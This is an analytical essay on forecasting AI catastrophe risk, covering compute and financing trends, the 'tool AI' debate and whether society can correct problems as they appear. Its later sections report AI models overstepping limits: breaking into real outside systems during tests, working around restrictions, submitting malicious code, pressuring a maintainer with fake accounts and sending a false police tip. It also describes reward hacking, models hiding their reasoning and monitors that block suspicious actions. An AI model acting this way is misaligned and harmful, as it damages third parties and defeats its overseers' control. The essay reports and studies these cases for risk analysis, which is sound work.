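But the filing is much less alarming about the near future. If growth of 47% a quarter lasted, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. The operating loss included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which used no cash. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, which suggests that it had more demand than it could easily serve. Only $70 billion of the commitments falls due within a year, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026),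 and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

Other signs point to a shortage of compute rather than customers. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May, and Epoch AI found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Its August case study of Anthropic, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

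Finances therefore give fairly weak reason to expect a halt in 2027, but strong reason to expect one by the early 2030s. For investment to continue, revenue would have to keep rising at rates no company of this size has sustained, and a disappointing year or two could end the boom much earlier.

### What a crash would leave behind

A crash might begin if a leading AI company grew more slowly than it expected when it signed its contracts and couldn't pay for the computing capacity it had ordered. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and others. If it couldn't pay, they would lose revenue while still owing money to their own suppliers. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Lenders would lose money too. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* describes how private lenders provided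 that sum for Anthropic's chips in two months. Frightened investors would then refuse to finance new data centres, and chip makers would lose orders.

Two earlier crashes ruined investors but did not stop the technology from spreading. British railway share prices fell by more than half after 1845, and companies abandoned many of the lines that Parliament had approved. Yet the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, because builders finished much of what they had started. After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Several telecoms companies went bankrupt, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and internet use kept rising.

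AI hardware left after a halt wouldn't last as long as rails or cables. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Data centre buildings and connections to the power grid last longer, and trained models and published methods wouldn't wear out at all.

Chips would also keep improving, so the stock of compute could grow even if spending didn't. If spending stopped rising tomorrow, chips lasted six years and each dollar kept buying 49% more performance every year, the world's AI compute would still grow about twelvefold in five years. On the present trend, it would grow nearly a hundredfold. If spending fell by half and stayed there, compute would grow about sixfold. After an 80% cut, it would nearly triple. Those figures are probably too high for a severe crash, because chip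 designers would have less money for research, but compute would be very unlikely to shrink for long.

A crash would do even less to limit the use of existing models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once, using leading models. Creditors who took over a bankrupt company's chips would want to rent them out, perhaps cheaply. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen five- to tenfold each year, with better algorithms accounting for about a threefold fall. If an existing or nearly finished system could help people cause mass deaths, a crash might give them easier access to it.

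### Progress on slower-growing compute

To predict how much progress would slow, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, linked METR's time horizons to compute. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, A is how efficiently software turns that compute into ability, and E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation gives the speed at which researchers improve A. λ determines how much more experiments help, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

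Both horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total compute, the equations then imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the horizon's.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI with a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. They also checked part of the theory on two families of models, each trained in the same way at several sizes. Horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, but levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes.

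As a rough estimate from the same rule, if compute grew by only 49% a year instead of quadrupling, the time horizon would double about every 15 months instead of every four. Starting from 16 hours, it would still reach about two years of full-time work within a decade.

Better software might shorten the delay. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If abilities depend on compute multiplied by software efficiency, and growth in training compute slowed from fivefold a year to 49% a year, progress would continue at about 70% of its present pace with efficiency improving tenfold a year, or about half with efficiency improving only twofold.

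But efficiency gains may depend on growing compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the individual improvements they tested added up to less than tenfold. They attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more as compute increases, so companies may have gained much of their efficiency by building larger models.

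The largest model in those experiments had only 29 million parameters, so applying the results to leading systems means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks is a major source of improvement. Some evidence on the other side comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. This 31-fold gain required no additional chips, though some of it may come from using the existing ones more fully.

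Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, even a huge number of AI researchers would have to wait for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. Labour is a good substitute in the first model but almost no substitute in the second, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

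The most recent evidence, METR's investigation at Anthropic, supports the view that labour matters. METR credited AI with most of the company's recent speedup and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, according to a summary by Globaia. This suggests that progress depends less closely on compute than it did when Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model. It doesn't show that progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's compute was still growing very quickly.

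If compute remains the main driver of AI progress, the years before spending levels off are unusually important. *METR time horizons* reports that some people inside AI companies used to expect AGI either during the current build-up of chips or much later. On that view, forecasters can't count on the coming halt to protect against what companies build before it. Even if spending rose no faster than it does now and stopped rising at 5% of world output, the compute added each year would by then be about 17 times what it was when spending was at 1%.

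## AI that stays a tool

Even if growth in computing power slows around 2030, companies may build very capable systems before then. A forecaster who expects this can still give a low estimate by assuming that those systems will remain tools. A translation program is an example of such a tool, and people don't fear that it will seize power, however well it translates.

To take control from humanity, an AI would have to keep pursuing some goal after people wanted it to stop. If no AI ever does that, none will take control, however capable AI becomes. People could still use AI to kill one another, so a forecaster who relies on this future needs a separate argument about misuse.

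### How to tell whether an AI is a tool

The word "tool" is vague and might even cover a system that ran a whole company by itself for the shareholders. The claim that AI will stay a tool becomes testable if it means that AI meets three conditions. It does bounded tasks, each with a stated end, a budget and limits on what the AI may access or change. It has no lasting goals, so it keeps no aims of its own between tasks and does nothing to keep itself running. It needs a person's approval for consequential steps, such as spending money or changing a system that other people depend on.

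Records of an AI's actions can show whether it kept to its limits and waited for approval. Lasting goals are much harder to detect, because an AI that concealed them might behave for years just like one that had none.

### From Google Maps to Scientist AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) popularised the phrase "tool AI". Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the institute, which expected advanced AI to act on its own to maximise some measure of success. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can reject that route, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver into accepting.

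In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve a result. The tool displays that action, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. He thought this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since nearly all existing software could run that way.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or criticising another system's design. Together they could do anything an AGI could. Some would develop new services, so AI could still speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. In medical research, for example, different systems would propose experiments, run them and compare the results, while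 doctors, patients and regulators kept their present roles. No system would have the job of curing cancer by whatever means worked. Many of the services are agents in a modest sense, since they can drive cars and operate laboratory robots, but they are not general agents with open-ended goals.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea of a system that doesn't act. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and very little ability to act. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

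The system would give each theory T a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data D and how briefly someone could state it:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, it would average over all the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

The averaging matters when the system checks other AIs, which is one of its main intended uses. Suppose an agent in a chemistry laboratory proposes an experiment. A theory with 70% of the weight implies that the experiment is safe, and a theory with the other 30% implies a one-in-ten chance of a toxic leak. The average risk is 3%, so a safety limit of 1% would block the experiment, while a system that used only the likelier theory would allow it.

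Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far used such methods only for fairly short theories in particular fields. The checker would also have to be at least as capable as the agent it checked. And although a Scientist AI has no goals, a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers, so whether it stays a tool depends on its users.

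### Predicting tools and recommending them

A low estimate depends on predicting that AI *will* stay a tool, whereas much of this literature argues that it *should*. Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI because they saw the leading companies heading in the opposite direction. Drexler presented his model both as a description of how AI was developing and as advice about how to continue. He expected services to come first, but thought people would probably build general agents eventually unless actively prevented, because so many want to. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes his work as exploring options rather than forecasting.

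Karnofsky came closest to a prediction, but he based it on the software of 2012. These writers therefore give forecasters good reasons to think that tool-like AI is possible and safer, but forecasters need other reasons to expect the world to settle for it. Those who expect this usually assume that developers can choose whether to build agents, that customers prefer to stay in control, and that limited services can do nearly everything worth doing.

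### Can developers choose?

Drexler's argument that AI can stay a tool starts from evolution. Animals that failed to protect themselves left no descendants, so every intelligent creature we know has a drive to survive. Developers select AI models for how well they do tasks, not for whether they survive. Drexler accepts that an AI with a persistent, unlimited goal would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, but he thinks such goals come from particular design choices, not from intelligence itself.

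Critics object that training can produce an agent even if nobody designs one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites, among other examples, OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio and colleagues add that a model trained only to predict text does not pursue goals, but that developers usually train it further in ways that give it goals.

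Even a system that only gives advice might lead its owners to build an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical person who asks an AI for the best plan that uses the available resources. The AI is itself one of the most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The AI could recommend this without wanting anything, because the advice could be correct.

Developers decide which accounts and machines an AI can reach, how long it runs and when it must ask permission. They have less control over how persistently it pursues a task, because persistence is part of what makes it useful. Hardly anyone would buy a model that gave up at every obstacle, even though it would be safe.

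### Will customers keep control?

The best-known argument that AI won't stay a tool comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If human checks take up half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. The checks also become less useful as the software improves. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked from its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games.

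Gwern also thinks people want results rather than advice. A traveller, for example, would rather arrive than have excellent directions. He concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but thinks the pressure to use them will remain.

Drexler replies that speed matters mostly in what he calls tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, and he expects AI to take those over. Strategic decisions leave more time. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one in moments. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority.

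People at the top will probably keep formal authority, since they rarely volunteer to give up power. But most of an organisation's work consists of smaller decisions made lower down, where Gwern's argument about cost and speed is much stronger. Formal authority can also stop involving real scrutiny. A manager who has approved 500 good suggestions in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. Gwern also reports signs that a shortage of drone pilots in the US Air Force was turning the remaining ones into rubber stamps.

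Competition makes this worse, because one cautious customer can't keep the others cautious. Karnofsky considered that teams racing for power might choose to build agents. He replied that they would be ignoring ordinary good sense about safety, and that security measures should be used to stop them. That may be sound policy, but it means no longer predicting that AI will stay a tool without such measures.

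### Are limited services enough?

Gwern also claims, more originally, that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning itself involves choosing what to do. An AI learns faster if it can decide which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and what experiment to try next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool.

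This argument is strong against Karnofsky's version of tool AI but much weaker against Drexler's, because Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. He counts even a network's choice of which parts of an image to process as a kind of action. Such choices can make a system far more capable without giving it any aim beyond the current job. AlphaGo learned by acting, but its task ends when the game does. Drexler similarly says that an AI can acquire skills through open-ended exploration and then use them for bounded work.

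The services view is harder to apply to long, vaguely defined projects. To build a profitable company, for example, somebody has to divide the work into bounded jobs, notice when the division was wrong and keep the overall aim in view for years. Drexler gives this work to people with AI advisers. If they turn out to be slow or bad at it, owners will want an AI to do it, and that AI will need an aim that lasts for years. Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that services working together could develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

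### What AI experts believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out how specialists' views on these questions fit together. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI-safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

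| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

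People who expected AI to have no goals were also more likely to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerated the risks. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". The opposite outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combined an expectation that AI would have self-preservation drives with concern about catastrophe. These outlooks are tendencies rather than two separate groups of people. The average answer on whether future AIs would be tools was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly neutral.

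Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better. Of those more familiar with it, 29% expected AI to be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

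Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Also, only about two dozen respondents knew either concept well. They probably included most of the ten or so safety researchers, who firmly rejected the idea that we can always turn AI off and mostly came from a single fellowship programme. Field also had respondents read a short article, in most cases one that warned about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement, since people can't learn a subject from one article.

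Field's results show agreement with statements, not probability estimates, so the link Growiec and Prettner draw between these outlooks and low or high estimates is only a reasonable guess. Someone could agree that people overstate the risks and still put them at 5%.

### The agents of 2026

Companies now sell agents to the public. In September, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, each of which has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A Dot keeps working after its user closes the chat, and it can send email and buy things through the accounts the user connects. In December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on a cheaper plan, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's rival, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within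 a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Both products can read emails and calendars and use people's logins (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

These products are still tools in some respects, since they serve the user's aims and Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. But looking after someone's affairs indefinitely is not a bounded task, and the approval step protects people only as long as they read what they are approving. Buyers seem to want some control without having to do the work themselves.

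Large teams of agents fit Drexler's picture better. In September, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, had written in 11 days (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). In October, Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to write a computer-checked proof of a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). Each team did exceptionally difficult work without needing a goal beyond the project. But a computer could check every line of the proofs, and few other projects have such a clear test of when the job is done.

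### When models left their tests

The most important evidence about tool-like AI in 2026 comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

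Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain as confusion. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, even though the same model, when asked separately, often called such an attack harmful. The test ran with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

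In October, Anthropic reported a wider set of unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during its tests and its internal use of Claude. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but it and several governments took new precautions in response.

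These incidents are strong evidence against the idea that AI will stay within limits because someone has stated them. The models took consequential steps that nobody had approved. Their tasks had limits only as long as the test environment did, and when the environment failed, the models did not set limits themselves.

The evidence about goals is much less clear. Anthropic attributed the four break-ins to recklessness in pursuing a task that people had set, which is different from pursuing a private aim. An AI with secret long-term plans would also have good reason to avoid conspicuous attacks during a test, but that makes the absence of such plans hard to confirm. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test.

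The replays offer some support for the designs that Drexler and Bengio and colleagues recommend. If a model often condemns an attack when asked about it separately, a second system that reviewed each plan might stop many of the attacks that the first would carry out. The second system could still miss some attacks, though, and a company would have to accept the cost and delay of the reviews.

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said they wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system before giving it much weight. They now have examples of deception and unauthorised attacks, though not of an AI seeking power for itself. Forecasters whose estimates were low because they expected AI to do only what people approved should raise them. Those who relied on AI having no lasting goals can still hold that position, but it is the hardest part of the tool view to check. A lack of lasting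 goals also protects people less as tasks get longer, because an AI that recklessly pursues a year-long assignment could do much of the damage that people fear from one with its own goals.

Even if AI were guaranteed to remain a tool, people could still use it to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues list designing biological weapons as a possible misuse of a Scientist AI, and Drexler expects AI services to give malicious people more power. The sceptics in the 2023 study thought human misuse of AI was slightly more likely to cause extinction than an AI's own intentions were.

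## Muddling through by adapting as problems appear

A forecaster can accept that AI will act on its own and that people will misuse it, and still give a low estimate, but only if they expect people to fix each problem before it grows enough to kill hundreds of millions. The sceptic who compared humanity to an immune system reasoned this way. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the adequacy of society's response as one of four main points that divided sceptics from worried participants in its 2023 study.

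### Lindblom's small corrections

The phrase "muddling through" comes from *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959), in which the political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an official responsible for inflation policy. By the textbook method, the official would rank every value at stake, from full employment to protecting small savings, list every possible policy, including abolishing markets, and work out which was best overall. Nobody has the time or knowledge for that. A real official picks a simple goal such as steady prices, compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and tries again if the results disappoint.

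Lindblom thought this was a sensible way to govern. Officials have some idea what a small step will do, because it resembles earlier ones, and they can reverse a mistake before it does much damage. No single official has to think of everything, either. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom held that every important interest has a watchdog that will object if a policy neglects that interest.

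In 1964 another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, replied that the method works only if existing policy is already fairly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same over time. AI meets the last two conditions poorly. Relying on watchdogs may also be harder with AI, because someone who loses money to a chatbot's bad advice can complain or sue, but the possible victims of a catastrophe in 2060 have not yet been harmed.

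### Four premises about AI

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Harms grow gradually, so small ones come before large ones.
2. People notice the early harms and survive them.
3. They respond by fixing the causes.
4. The fixes keep pace with new dangers.

Other kinds of disaster give the first premise some support, since small wars, epidemics and accidents are much more common than large ones. Suppose AI disasters followed a similar pattern, and each tenfold rise in deaths made an event three times rarer. There would be about 2,700 events that killed at least 50 people for every one that killed at least 800 million. The chance that the first was a catastrophe would be below 0.04%, so people would almost certainly get plenty of warning.

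That calculation assumes that small and large disasters have the same kinds of causes. This seems plausible for accidents and much misuse. It is much less plausible for an AI that wanted power and was waiting for a good opportunity, because such an AI would have no reason to attempt small takeovers first.

In his 2023 essay *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky made the best-known case that imperfect methods might be enough. He argued that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Developers would first have to build AI of roughly human ability that behaves as they intend. Fairly basic measures might achieve this, such as training that rarely rewards deception, tests in unusual situations, and AIs that check one another. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so success would depend partly on luck.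 If this worked, companies could run many copies of these AIs to do safety research, improve security and look for dangerous systems, which would let the defence grow along with the threat.

Karnofsky's essay is good evidence against the view that catastrophe is nearly certain, but it doesn't support a low estimate. He wrote that he didn't want anyone to relax, and his argument would still hold if the chance of success were 50%. A forecaster who expects capabilities to keep rising and still puts the risk at 1% has to expect muddling through to work about 99 times in 100.

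### The ozone layer and COVID-19

The repair of the ozone layer fits all four premises. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

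The damage grew over decades, so the thirteen years between the first warning and the treaty did not matter very much. Even so, people were lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that the chemical industry might have developed compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

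COVID-19 shows that a fast response can still come too late. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. Scientists published the virus's genome within two weeks, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on December 2, 2020, beating the previous record for vaccine development by several years. By then the virus had reached almost every country. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. A disease fifty times as deadly would have killed nearly 10% of humanity, and scientists might not have produced a vaccine any sooner.

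The pandemic also followed a clear warning. SARS, a related disease, had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. Taiwan, which SARS hit hard, responded to COVID-19 much faster than most of the countries that had avoided SARS. So people do learn from warning events, but mainly when they were harmed themselves.

AI is changing faster than the ozone layer did. If a response took as long as the vaccine did, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would grow more than sixfold in that time at the recent pace. Task length doesn't measure danger, but a remedy designed for one generation of models might well have to work on a much more capable one.

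### Failures with no second chance

Muddling through relies on learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky objected in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to control dangerously capable AI on the first serious try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

The usual reply is that people get to practise on weaker systems. An AI that tried to take over would also be trying for the first time, against opponents who might have spent years catching less capable ones. Yudkowsky answers that a method can work on weak systems and fail on strong ones, because the strong ones have options that the weak ones lacked. This practice therefore helps most if the faults in weaker models have the same causes as the faults that would matter later.

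There is some evidence that researchers can find at least one kind of fault before it causes a disaster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in training by cheating instead of doing the task. Researchers trained a model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, and gave advice on making bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not behave as badly. The experiment identified a plausible cause of serious misbehaviour, but the researchers knew which fault they had planted, and a fault that nobody suspects would be harder to find.

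A second objection is that AI systems may hide their problems, so people never see the early harms they are supposed to learn from. Developers can encourage this by mistake. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it may teach a model to conceal how it really reasons. People also overlook visible problems. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

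Third, the response may be slower than the change. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This shows that a company can catch up once it sees it is falling behind, but Anthropic did so by stopping part of its work, which a company under more pressure from rivals might be unwilling to do. The clean-up was also incomplete, and Anthropic suspects the remaining faults contributed to the break-ins it disclosed in July.

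### How fast people responded in 2026

Several problems in 2026 tested how quickly companies and governments could respond.

| Problem | When people found it | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models broke into real systems during tests | July, for the first cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed | Pauses and new monitoring at Anthropic within about a month | Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations in October, ten weeks after its first disclosure |
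| Regulators had to decide whether the break-ins broke EU law | July | Formal requests for information by mid-October, about three months later | Formal investigations in December or January at the earliest |
| Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking | Before its release in April | Restricted release from the start | Most of the AI-found flaws on Anthropic's public list not marked as fixed by November |
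| Some widely used cryptography had mathematical weaknesses | "In recent months", as of December 5 | Prompt private report to the US government, then a public warning on December 2 | Anthropic and OpenAI to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, and US federal agencies by 2030 |

Detection was the weakest step in handling the break-ins. The configuration mistake behind Anthropic's cases came from a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. Until then, it had generally checked only a sample of records from these tests, after the tests had finished. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts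 AI models.

The companies acted quickly once they knew. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. But its August measures mostly concerned cybersecurity tests and escapes from closed environments. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations only in October, after it had found Claude's unintended actions on other websites. The Philadelphia police, who had received the false murder tip in July, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to October coverage of the case.

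Outsiders did a lot of the correcting, much as Lindblom would have expected, and no one involved needed a master plan for AI. A rival's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and the UK AI Security Institute found and reported another incident in its own tests.

Governments were slower. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In December the European Commission was still assessing the replies. Investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), but the law exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers tests at all. Legislators had evidently worried more about AI that companies sell than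 about AI they are still testing. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to one of the models involved, before the Commission had decided whether to investigate.

### More flaws than fixes

With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acted before any harm occurred. It gave the model only to selected customers so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything comparable. In September OpenAI took a similar step by initially limiting its Astra model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

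The head start was short, because Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June, two months after the restricted release. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other essential services (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

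Defenders haven't been able to repair software as fast as AI finds flaws in it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. An AI can find a flaw very quickly, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm it, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it.

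The backlog is not yet a disaster. People recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of them, according to figures published by the French technology site Clubic. The steady share is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that attackers can't use most of the flaws AI finds, but the number they exploit has still roughly doubled.

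### The weakness in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to discover that some of the cryptography securing internet traffic is weaker than experts had believed. The flaws are mathematical, so they have existed for as long as the cryptography has. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, so outsiders can't work out how long the government and the companies knew before warning everyone else.

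The secrecy makes it harder for a society to notice its problems and correct them. On December 3, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They were judging from a vague public warning, and the companies didn't say what they had found until two days later. Publishing the details would have let more people check the claim, but it would also have helped attackers.

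The remedy is a set of newer, "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers, which might one day break today's encryption. The selection of these methods is an example of muddling through done well. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, spent almost a decade vetting them, and every round of evaluation removed at least one candidate after someone found a flaw, as Johnson (2026) recounts in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*. NIST also supports several methods in case one fails.

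It was also lucky that the replacement was ready. People had spent years preparing for a different threat. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the switch to new methods was already under way. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, people might have needed years just to choose a replacement.

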